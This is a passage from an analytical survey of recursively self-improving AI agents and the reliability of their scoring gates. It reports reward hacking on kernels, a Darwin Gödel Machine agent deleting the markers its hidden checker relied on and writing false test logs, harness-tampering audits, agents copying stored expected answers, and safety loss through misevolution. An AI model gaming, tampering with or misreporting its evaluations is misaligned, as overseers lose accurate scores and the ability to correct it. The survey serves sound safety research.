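Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, report a result that seems to point the other way. Their system, AIDE², improves a research agent by rewriting the agent's code. The agent, in turn, improves programs for tasks such as training machine-learning models. To grade a version of the agent, AIDE² gives it a fixed budget, lets it work towards visible scores, and then averages hidden scores for the programs it submits. A rewrite replaces the current version only if its grade is higher.

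In one eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. That same agent wrote all 99 rewrites, so the improved versions did not propose their own successors.

Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on kernel tasks, which had not been used in the selection. They tested 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to train with it. A combination counted as hacking if the kernel became more than 2% faster when tested alone but, during training, crashed or lost more than half of that speed-up.

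| Agent | Rate of reward hacking | Combinations out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 55% | 21 |
| Version accepted at step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Version accepted at step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Human-designed agent | 39% | 15 |

The result doesn't contradict the earlier study. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* followed agents with a fixed design as their searches grew longer. Srikanth and colleagues compared agents with different designs, each of which searched for 20 steps. A better design could reduce reward hacking at every point in a search even if the hacking still increased as the search went on. The rates aren't comparable because the two studies used different models and counted different things as reward hacking.

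The hidden grade probably explains part of the fall. An agent that raised its visible scores without improving the programs would have received a low grade, and its rewrite would have failed. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites with grades did better than the current version on the visible scores but worse on the hidden ones. A gate that used the visible scores would have ranked them above the current version.

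The final version also reminds its language model, whenever it writes code, that a hidden test will determine the score and that robust solutions are better. This reminder could plausibly carry over to kernels. Another new feature penalizes solutions with suspiciously high scores, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on runs from other benchmarks, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

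They don't claim to know which rewrites reduced the hacking, or that self-improvement reduces it in general. The measurements come from a single series of agents. The difference between 39% for the human-designed agent and 32% for the final version is only three combinations out of 38. The fall from 21 to 12 is larger, but a second series could still turn out differently.

The same run is some of the best evidence for the third premise. The final version did better than the starting one on four benchmarks that hadn't influenced the selection. On ALE-Bench, for example, its average score was 1,790, compared with 1,536 for the starting version and 1,511 for the human-designed agent. The final version also improved a weather-forecasting program, a kind of task that selection did not include. A fixed grade based on varied hidden tests therefore selected for abilities that were useful elsewhere,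 at least as other benchmarks measure them.

### Hidden tests

Defenders of a fixed criterion can point to the compiler task. If the search had compared the two compilers on the hidden tests, it would have kept the genuine one, which scored 43% on them, over the other, which scored 0%.

Designers can use hidden tests to check the winner after selection or to select it, but they can't fully do both at once. In the best-of-100 example, a second measurement with an independent error would give the winner about 1.8 on average, which is an unbiased estimate of its true score. Garrabrant recommends this use, with one proxy for choosing and another for estimating. AIDE² instead uses the hidden score to select the winner. The hidden score then becomes the proxy, and the winner's hidden score is too high on average for the same reason a visible one would be.

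In AIDE², the versions being graded never saw the hidden scores of their programs. But the agent that wrote the rewrites could read the grades of all earlier versions and use them to look for versions that did well on these particular tests. Hiding the tests from one part of a self-modifying system may therefore leave another part free to optimise for them. The gains on the four outside benchmarks suggest that this did little harm in 99 attempts, but they are weaker evidence about a loop that runs for a million attempts.

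Garrabrant thinks secret proxies may work against opponents of ordinary intelligence but are unlikely to stop a superintelligent one. Even a perfectly secret test finds only the problems it covers. The supervised C compiler, for example, would have passed any number of hidden tests made up of valid programs.

### Several measures at once

Designers can also combine several scores so that their errors partly cancel. If the gate in the best-of-100 example uses the average of two scores with independent errors, the winner's expected true score rises from 1.77 to about 2.05. With ten scores it reaches about 2.39, close to the 2.51 that a perfect measure would give.

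Averaging scores helps only with errors that the scores don't share. If half of the error's variance is common to all of them, perhaps because every test suite leaves out security, no number of scores will raise the expected true score above 2.05. Averaging doesn't help with Cauchy errors either, because the average of ten independent Cauchy errors varies as widely as a single one. The median would be safer, since one faulty timer could not move it far.

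Zhao and colleagues added visible tests to *SpecBench* that combined several features. The gap for one database task shrank from 35 percentage points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that has the necessary skill but lacks a reason to use it. When a task is very hard, the extra tests may only give the agent more demands to satisfy one by one.

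In the earlier study, agents also reviewed their own work for signs of reward hacking after each improvement in the visible score. With these reviews, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. An agent's review of its own work is therefore a doubtful addition to the list of measures.

### Stopping early

If hard selection causes the problem, designers could select less hard. Garrabrant suggests avoiding extremal effects by choosing an option whose score is high but still within a familiar range. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post on the same mathematics, concludes that if the error is independent, designers can optimise fully when its distribution has light tails but should optimise less when the tails are heavy.

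Designers need to know whether the criterion's errors are normal or Cauchy. In the table, stopping after six candidates is the best policy with Cauchy errors, but with normal errors it gives up about half the gain from 100 candidates. Designers can't observe the errors directly, but a winner that scores 46 when most other candidates score between −3 and 3 should make them suspect Cauchy errors.

Another way to hold back is to limit how far a system may move from its starting point. Developers who train language models on human ratings often subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how much the new model's output probabilities differ from the old model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. To raise its average score by 10, a model can produce an output that scores 1,000 in one case out of 100, or one that scores a million in one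 case out of 100,000. The second model behaves like the original almost all the time. If the original model already produced such outputs often enough, as it does when scores are heavy-tailed, the penalty shrinks towards zero as the outputs become rarer and more extreme. The average score can then rise without limit, with almost no penalty and no real improvement.

When scores are light-tailed, outputs with extreme scores are so unlikely under the original model that making them more common greatly increases the KL divergence from it. A limit on the divergence therefore also limits how much the score can rise.

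The kernel experiments only modestly support stopping early. The gap between visible and hidden success was already 26.4 percentage points at step 10, though it was larger at step 100. On *SpecBench*, the gap was above zero throughout the search, and in several settings it grew during the later steps. Stopping early also limits what a self-modifying system can achieve. AIDE² found its last improvement at step 85, and that version had the highest grade and the lowest measured rate of reward hacking.

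## Can the system interfere with its own scoring?

A system tampers with its scoring when it raises its score by changing the evaluator or the evaluator's inputs or records. Gaming means exploiting the tests without changing them, as the agent that submitted a lookup table instead of a C compiler did. The coding agent with 200 tests would be gaming them if it added a file of hints about the tasks, and tampering if it edited the script that counts the passes.

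Tampering can do more lasting damage, because a changed evaluator also scores every later candidate. Suppose a rewrite makes the script report 200 passes regardless of the actual results. The gate accepts the rewrite because 200 is more than the current version's 120. No later candidate can score above 200, so the gate rejects them all, including real improvements, and the tampered version stays in use. The argument for a fixed criterion assumes, as its fourth premise, that nothing like this happens.

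A system can tamper with its score without changing its criterion. The realistic chess agent would do this if it made the chess program report false wins, because its utility function would then be correctly scoring false information.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this problem with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which lets an agent change its own inputs however it chooses. For example, an agent with a camera could make the camera show anything. The paper compares four kinds of agent, which seek reward, a goal, correct predictions and knowledge respectively.

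The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as an input. According to LessWrong's *delusion box*, the agent would replace that input with whatever signals the maximum reward, regardless of the effect on the outside world. Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. Under reasonable conditions, the reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like one whose only task is to keep its code intact, much like the hedonistic agent with its perfect score.

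Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as expected. It presumably gains little from using the box, since inputs it writes itself teach it nothing about the world. But this result doesn't help designers who want an agent to write code or play chess.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between tampering with a reward function and tampering with its input. They illustrate the first with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

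a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so a should be 1 and b should be −1. By mistake, the agent starts with a = −1 and b = 1. It can flip the sign of either number by stepping on a particular square. If it visits the user, the user sets both numbers correctly.

A standard agent, like the hedonistic one, maximises the rewards it will actually receive, so it sets both numbers to 1 and collects the maximum reward. The remedy is to make the agent judge its plans by its present reward function, as the realistic and ignorant chess agents do. It then gains nothing just by making later rewards larger. Everitt and colleagues trace this remedy to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine.

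Unlike the ignorant version, the realistic version predicts how a change to its reward function would change its later actions. Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three.

| Agent | What it collects | Reward per step by its own function | Reward per step by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Diamond and rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Realistic | Rocks | 2 | −2 |
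| Ignorant | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

The realistic agent avoids both the special squares and the user, so it doesn't tamper, but it protects the original mistake and scores worst on the intended function. The ignorant agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects the diamond. But it also has no reason to protect a correct function from accidental changes.

These results need assumptions like those of the earlier theorem, for example that other people don't react to the reward function itself. The remedy also doesn't supply a good reward function, and Everitt and colleagues leave open the problem of finding one.

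Judging plans by the present reward function also doesn't protect the function's input. In another of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving. The present function would give this plan full reward, because it already rewards a car fully for appearing to have arrived.

Hibbard suggested calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A car that knows about the GPS bug still believes it is far from its destination, so exploiting the bug would not increase its reward. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly. Suppose the car's model stores 90% confidence that it has arrived as (0.9, 0.1), and an updated model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old model would read the updated version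 as only 10% confidence that the car has arrived.

This is awkward for a system that often rewrites its own model of the world, because it has to either update the reward function to match each new model or stop changing the model. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with a fixed reward function may have reason to preserve its old model if it foresees the problem.

The agent's beliefs must also be accurate, because an agent with a bad model will have serious failures much simpler than tampering. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* illustrates this with someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

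For self-modifying agents built on language models, the gate scores a candidate after running it, so the closest equivalent of the remedy is to save a copy of the evaluator before the run and score with that copy. This would defeat the rewrite that always reports 200 passes, but it would not detect a candidate that gives false information to an unmodified evaluator.

### From EURISKO to the Darwin Gödel Machine

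One of the earliest reported cases of false information involves EURISKO, which gave its concepts a numerical value called Worth. The science writer George Johnson describes how Worth changed as the program designed fleets for a space-battle game. The energy gun started at 500 and fell to 100 as EURISKO discovered how easily armour stopped it, while more useful weapons rose towards the maximum of 1,000. Each concept also recorded its creator. At first this was always Lenat, but increasingly it was the rule that had produced the concept.

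According to a widely repeated account, one rule gained a very high Worth by adding its name to the credits for other rules' valuable discoveries. If so, the rule falsified the record used to reward discoverers but left the reward method unchanged.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) produced a better-documented case. It started with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. The weights of the agent's language model stayed fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent studies the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, creating a new agent. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

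The system favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but it may pick any agent in the archive. It doesn't require a candidate to beat the current version, and it keeps agents that score worse than their parents because their descendants may do better. The line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, included two such drops in score.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks used in the experiment, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and making several attempts at a task, then choosing the best. At least part of the gain carries over to other tasks. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the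 first agent, although Polyglot was not used to select it.

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine project sometimes claimed to have used tools they had not. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by one of the organisations behind the project, describes an agent that wrote a false log of successful tests, then later read the log and mistakenly concluded that its code had passed.

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate experiment to see whether the system could fix this. The agent's software added special markers to the record whenever the model actually used a tool. A checking program then searched the model's own text for these markers, because their presence there would show that the model had imitated a tool call. An agent earned one point if it made no false claims, and a second if it also used tools every time it called the model. Its final score was the average over three tasks.

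In 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 with changes that partly solved the problem. Another reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers, which it had been instructed not to change. It still made false claims about tool use. The checking program, which was hidden from the agent, still worked as designed but had nothing left to detect. A gate that relied on the score would have ranked this agent above the one that made real progress.

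According to Sakana AI, the researchers discovered the removal because the archive keeps a traceable record of every code change. A comment in the changed code describes the edit as a move to a more structured log format, so the agent may not have been trying to deceive the checker, but the score was misleading regardless of intent. Hiding the checking program from the agents seemed to help, since Zhang and colleagues saw more such cases when the agents could read it.

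### An audit of five systems

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched for similar edits in published runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and four other systems. A harness is the software around a language model.

They classify each suspicious edit in two ways. The first is the part of the loop that it affects: running a version, evaluating it, selecting versions, recording results, or passing information to later rounds. The second is the obligation that it violates:

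- Measurements must support the conclusions drawn from them.
- Records must match what happened.
- Calculations and decisions must follow the proper procedure.
- The agent must stay within its permissions.
- Protected files and data must remain intact.
- Results must be attributed to the right source.
- Nothing required may be missing.

In one example, an edit made the system save a perfect score in place of the measured accuracy. This edit affects recording and violates the obligation to keep records that match what happened.

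The published runs had no verified labels, so Wang and colleagues first tested possible auditors on edits they already knew to be tampering or harmless. They had a language model insert tampering edits into real code changes, along with harmless edits in the same places that appeared to serve the same purpose. GPT 5.6 Luna, the model they chose for the audit, found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. They then used it to audit the published runs.

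| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

ScientistOne is a research system that edits its task files and shared settings but doesn't evolve its own harness. The other four improve agents or their workflows over repeated rounds.

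These rates probably overstate how often the systems raised their own scores by tampering. Wang and colleagues' definition doesn't require an edit to benefit the new version, so a missing file or a wrongly attributed result can count as tampering.

False alarms could also add up. If Luna had an independent 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each of ten harmless edits in an iteration, it would flag at least one 48% of the time. The real figure may be lower, because the researchers designed their harmless edits to resemble tampering, and ordinary edits may look less suspicious. However, Luna also missed about a quarter of the tampering in the test. Wang and colleagues checked only a sample of Luna's findings by hand, so the table is better evidence that the problem is widespread than of its exact frequency.

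The breakdown by type is less certain still. Luna classified 59% of the findings in HyperAgents as concerning evaluation, and a notable 30% of those in the Darwin Gödel Machine as concerning recording. But when Luna had to find the inserted edits itself, it identified the correct part of the loop for only 40.2% of them, with missed edits counted as errors.

Selection did not reliably remove the suspicious edits. The final best agents averaged 5.2 findings of such edits in their ancestry in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, some dating from the first ten iterations. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent's records are sound. The agents' gains may still be real, since an agent can inherit a faulty log along with a better editing tool.

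### Reading the answers

A system can also get a false score without changing the evaluator. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that reviewed commercial contracts in a workspace containing saved results from earlier evaluations. The agents found the expected answers in these results, copied them, and passed all 47 cases. With the same instructions in a clean workspace, without tools or saved results, they passed only 68.1%. Across six test suites, runs with access to the answers always scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

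This is gaming by the definitions used here, because the agents did not alter the evaluator, its inputs or its records. They only read something they should not have been able to see, so protecting every test file against editing would not have prevented it.

A mistake in the test suite exposed the cheating. One case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation, which no honest reviewer would do, yet the agents passed it. Wahi now includes impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This can reveal cheating by methods the designers have not thought of, but it would miss an agent that copied most answers and deliberately failed the impossible case.

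The figures come from single runs of a private system, and other researchers cannot reproduce them directly. Removing the agents' tools may also have lowered the clean scores for reasons unrelated to the saved answers. The impossible case is stronger evidence, because an agent could hardly have passed it by analyzing contracts better.

### Putting the evaluator out of reach

The natural fix for all these cases is to separate the evaluator from the system it scores, for example by running the evaluator on another machine. If that machine also records the final score, an agent can't replace a low accuracy with a perfect one by editing its own code. Clearing old results from the agent's workspace before each run removes the saved answers.

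Designers can also divide control of the loop among separate components. In Wahi's later system, the model that drafts a change cannot apply it, and mechanical checks can reject a change even if a reviewing model approves it. Over about fifty iterations, the system recorded 13 rejections or reversals. In six of these, the reviewing model had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system caught these six only because it ran the tests again after applying each change.

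Separating the evaluator from the system works less well when the evaluator depends on information that the system supplies. The checking program in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment was hidden and unchanged, but it relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. A log kept by the tools would have been harder to falsify. An evaluator can also run a program's tests itself instead of trusting an agent's report that they passed. Independent checking is fairly easy for code but much harder for legal advice or a summary of research, where it may take as much work as producing the answer.

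Separation also doesn't correct a faulty evaluator. In one of Wahi's compliance suites, a data-processing error had labelled some faulty contracts as acceptable. An agent lost points for correctly noticing that tax clauses were missing, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. The optimiser had not changed the labels, and preventing it from doing so would have left the error in place.

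Finally, the barrier may fail. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working as agents become more capable, so they prefer to remove an agent's reason to tamper. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were not modifying themselves attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR reported in August that their main aim seemed to be to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked.

Removing the reason to tamper would be more robust in principle, but Everitt and colleagues say their designs still need to be turned into practical, scalable algorithms. Until then, designers of self-modifying systems have to rely largely on barriers and checking what gets past them.

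Designers also have to decide how much of the loop the system should be unable to modify. Zhang and colleagues keep the archive and the procedure for choosing parents fixed, but suggest letting future agents improve these too. An agent that could change how parents are chosen could favour its own descendants without changing any test or score. Zhang and colleagues also suggest exploring a component that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system but that the system cannot modify. To prevent this favouritism, that component would have to check how the system chooses parents as well as how it scores them.

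## Do small errors build up over many modifications?

The fifth premise is that what holds for one change holds for a long series. This assumption is safe if the evaluator measures the score perfectly, because each accepted version scores higher than the last. It is less safe if the system chooses its changes slightly badly, if the score leaves out something that people want, or if the measurements are noisy. An error too small to matter in one change can then recur over hundreds of changes.

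### Losses in the distant future

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps acting well through any number of modifications, but only if it always picks the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) relaxed this condition in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They call an agent an ε-optimizer if the expected value of its actions is at most ε below the best possible. As before, no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

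Their Theorem 7 concerns an agent that meets this standard when it starts and can then modify itself freely. By step t, the version in charge may be losing, in expectation, as much as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

of the value still available from that step on.

The growth comes from discounting. If γ is 0.9, a loss at step 11 counts for only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its size when the agent plans at step 1. An agent that tolerates a shortfall of 0.01 at step 1 can therefore choose a plan with a shortfall of 0.01/0.35, or about 0.03, at step 11. Each version can choose a successor with a shortfall 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times its own. An agent that cannot modify itself and stays within 0.01 of the best at every step avoids this growth.

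An error in the utility function, by contrast, doesn't build up over modifications. Suppose the agent always picks the best option by its own utility function, but this function differs from the correct one by up to ε at each step. By Theorem 9, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it has been modifying itself. The factor of 2 arises because the agent may overrate a bad plan and underrate a good one at the same time. The loss stays within this bound because the agent judges every successor by the same slightly wrong function and never accepts one that does worse by it.

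For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, where the most an agent can lose is 10, the two limits are as follows:

| Step | Largest loss from imperfect choices | Largest loss from an imperfect utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 31 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| 51 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.2 |

The two columns start at different levels because ε is a share of the total value in one and an error per step in the other. From about step 30, imperfect choices can cause the larger loss.

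If a fixed criterion is nearly right in every possible situation, the theorem limits the damage its errors can do over any number of modifications. But a real proxy can be far from right in some situations, as it was when the agent submitted a lookup table instead of a C compiler.

Tětek and colleagues also find a constant limit on the losses of an agent with slightly wrong beliefs about its surroundings. If its probabilities are off by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most about 1.65 out of 10. However, their agent always knows which policy it is installing. An agent that misjudges what a rewrite will do seems to belong with the imperfect choosers, whose losses can grow.

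They show that the growing limit is nearly exact by constructing an agent that comes close to it. An example with the same numbers is a series of programs, each handing over to the next, that can earn 1 a step by pressing a button. The first 66 programs press it and the rest do not. Judged from step 1, the loss is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, which is within the tolerance of 0.01. At step 67, the agent loses everything it could still have earned.

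This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say not every such agent will do so badly. The button agent concentrates its whole allowance for error on one distant disaster, whereas ordinary mistakes would probably be spread out. An agent that discounts less also declines more slowly. With γ = 0.99, the limit reaches the full value after about 900 steps.

People might also question whether the button agent has done anything wrong, since it lost less than 0.01 by the discounted sum its designers gave it. The result is worrying mainly because designers often discount to keep the calculations manageable and still care about what happens at step 67. The model also leaves out any way for people to correct the agent. If they could confirm at step 30 that the current version was still within 0.01 of the best, the limit would start growing again from 0.01.

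### Trading slow answers for fast ones

A series of changes can make a system worse even if the gate measures its own score without error. Moser and colleagues show this for a gate that tests every candidate exactly within a time limit, as in their Theorem 3. In Proposition 2, they construct a series of updates in which each update raises the time-limited score and lowers the true score.

Suppose a program is updated three times and tested on six tasks. The true score counts every correct answer, and the time-limited score counts only those that arrive before the limit. The first program solves all six tasks, but too slowly to score any points under the time limit. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but causes it to fail another.

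| Version | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because the number of successes rises by one each time. The losses don't lower that number, because the broken tasks had never counted towards it. Nobody in this example is trying to fool the gate, and the programs need no information about it. With more tasks, the decline can go on for longer. A program that starts with 2k slow correct answers can lose k of them in k updates.

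The starting program is artificial, since few people would choose a version that scores 0. Users who have no use for late answers would also be happy with all three updates. But a coding agent could make the same kind of trade with anything its tests don't cover, such as clear error messages or support for old file formats.

Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short time limit for everyday decisions and occasionally retesting with a longer one. With a limit long enough for the slow answers, the four versions would score 6, 5, 4 and 3, and designers who had saved the old versions could go back to the first. Designers would learn most by comparing the newest version with a much older one. If each update broke one task out of 200, random variation might hide the effect of a single update, but the combined effect of thirty would be easy to notice.

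They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of these longer tests. A system that could predict the tests might make its trades between them, or it might learn to do well on them while losing something that they also fail to measure.

### Fifty useless changes

In practice, gates rely on samples, so they sometimes accept a change that improves nothing. Suppose a system proposes 50 useless changes and the gate has a 5% chance of accepting each one, independently of the others. The chance that it rejects all of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance that it accepts at least one is about 92%. On average, it accepts 2.5 of them.

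*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the build-up of errors by making all the tests share one error budget. It replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test, and the designers choose δ, the total risk they will accept over the system's whole life. Before test number k, the system fixes the candidate and sets aside part of the budget, αₖ. It then collects fresh evidence and accepts the candidate only if a useless or harmful change would have had at most an αₖ chance of passing. Failed tests use up their share too, so the system can't keep trying without reducing the budget.

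One possible schedule is αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]. If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83%, the tenth about 0.045% and the fiftieth about 0.002%. These shares add up to 5% even if the tests go on forever. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. So the system has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement, compared with 92% for the first 50 tests alone under the simpler rule.

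There is therefore at least a 95% probability that the system's score never falls. This restores the fifth premise for the score, though not for what people want. The result also depends on the other parts of the argument, because the criterion must stay the same throughout and no candidate may alter the evaluator or the record of the budget.

The drawback is that real improvements become less likely to pass as the budget shrinks. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, a test with at most 512 observations detected a modest improvement 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the level the schedule allows for the tenth test. They also prove that if the strength of evidence from any single test has a fixed limit, the system will almost certainly stop accepting changes at some point, so it needs increasingly strong evidence to keep improving.

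In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues let a program adjust its own setting for a standard method of numerical integration. The score was the share of 36 problems that the program solved accurately enough. They ran 2,000 series of 40 rounds. When the gate relied on a quick screening with eight samples, 76.5% of the series contained at least one false acceptance. With the shared budget, none did, and the final score was 77.66% instead of 75.82%, but this required about nine times as many evaluations.

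However, a gate that gave every careful test its own 5% risk, with no shared budget, also made no false acceptances in this experiment, and it reached a slightly higher score with fewer evaluations. In four further simulations, the shared budget reduced the share of series with a false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%, but nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect. It also missed some real improvements, so the final scores were lower. Over 40 rounds, careful testing seems to have mattered more than sharing the budget, though only the shared budget comes with a guarantee for a series of any length.

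*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* found the shared budget too strict for language-model agents. It tested two versions of the gate proposed by Wu and colleagues over 30 rounds, on three benchmarks with two models and five runs each. One version never accepted an update, and the other accepted three across all its runs. The paper's own gate, TRUST, limits the share of accepted updates that are bad instead of the chance of accepting any bad update. After accepting some updates, it can therefore set an easier test for the next one while using the same amount of its error budget.

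The same experiments give an idea of how much false acceptances hurt performance. The simple gate required only a higher score, and almost half of the updates it accepted were not improvements. Its agents still gained 23.6 percentage points on average, compared with 24.8 for TRUST. In the worst of the six settings, the simple gate gained 7.9 points and TRUST 11.6. At some point in an average run, the simple gate's agents fell about 5 points below an earlier peak. The errors therefore did damage, but the good updates made up for most of it within 30 rounds.

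TRUST's guarantee allows a slow decline. In the tests, it treated an update as unacceptable only if it lowered the true score by at least 10 points. Three updates that each lowered the score by 9 points would not have counted as errors, although together they would have lowered it by 27. Wu and colleagues cite work by Jean Feng and others on medical software, where this kind of decline is called "bio-creep". Each new version is almost as good as the last, but the latest is much worse than the first. This didn't happen in the TRUST experiments, where the largest average fall from a peak in any setting was 0.27 points.

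### What happens to properties outside the score

These statistical gates protect only what they measure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines what else changes when language-model agents improve themselves. It uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unwanted or harmful behaviour.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through real software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies it had learned. Shao and colleagues then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those notes. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes, but only 54.4% with them. The share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the notes alone.

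The effect is large, but the agent was tested only before and after the three rounds, so the change may have happened a little in each round or almost entirely in the first.

A second experiment is better evidence of a gradual build-up. Two smaller models with 7 billion parameters trained themselves for 200 steps by inventing coding problems and solving them. Every ten steps, Shao and colleagues measured how often the models responded safely to a standard set of harmful requests. The smoothed rate of safe responses fell as training went on, and they describe the loss of safety as cumulative. The training rewarded the models for useful coding practice, and they became less willing to refuse harmful requests as an unintended side effect.

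Accumulated experience can also teach an agent to pursue good ratings at its users' expense. In 40 test cases, the researchers gave agents a history of earlier conversations and the ratings that followed. In one case, a medical agent had learned that reassurance earned good ratings. When a user reported having been shot, it offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Several leading models made similar choices in more than 60% of the cases. But the researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the result shows how agents use such memories, not how often they would acquire them.

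In the coding experiments, the agents could improve at their tasks while getting worse at something the tasks did not test, much as the program in the six-task example became faster but gave fewer correct answers. The widening gap between visible and hidden scores during single runs on the kernel tasks had a similar cause. A gate that judged coding problems perfectly would have provided no basis for rejecting any of the changes that made these agents less safe.

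Designers can respond by monitoring the system's behaviour separately from its score. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Goal Drift Index, which measures how far a system's answers have moved from those of the first version. Comparing each version only with the previous one could miss a slow movement. If the answers move by 0.03 in the same direction in every cycle, a comparison with the previous version always shows 0.03, but a comparison with the first shows 0.45 after fifteen cycles, which passes the alarm threshold of 0.44.

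The index is a weighted average of four kinds of change: meaning (38%), the overall distribution of answers (29%), format and length (21%) and vocabulary (12%). Sahoo and colleagues learned the weights from a small set of answers that people had labelled.

They tested the method on 189 tasks with the model Qwen3-8B. In each cycle the model answered a task, received a prompt based on an assessment of its answer, and tried again, for up to 20 cycles. This is a mild form of self-modification, closer to revising an essay than to rewriting a program. The monitor also checked explicit constraints, such as not inventing facts, and stopped the process if the index passed its threshold.

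| Type of task | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

On average, the drift rose at first and levelled off after three to five cycles. More than half of the violations on the truthfulness tasks were fabrications, yet the quality score for those tasks rose slightly.

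It is hard to tell how much of this stability is due to the monitor. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same tasks without it, and stopping a run once its drift passes 0.44 helps keep the average below 0.44. The paper also gives two incompatible figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks on which the process settled before the last cycle.

A more basic weakness is that the index measures change, not harm. A model moves away from its first version even when it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. A model that was badly aligned from the start and never changes has a drift of zero, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge. The index is most useful when designers have good reason to trust the first version and can look into the alarms themselves.

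### Undoing changes that did not pay off

Most of these gates test a change once, when the system proposes it, but an older method keeps testing it afterwards. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a system that can change its own policy, including the part that controls how the policy is changed. Before each change, the system saves the parts of the policy it is about to replace. At certain checkpoints, the success-story algorithm works backwards through these saved parts and undoes every change that has not been followed by a higher rate of reward.

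At time t, let R(t) be the total reward so far. The average reward since an earlier checkpoint t′ is

[R(t) − R(t′)] / (t − t′).

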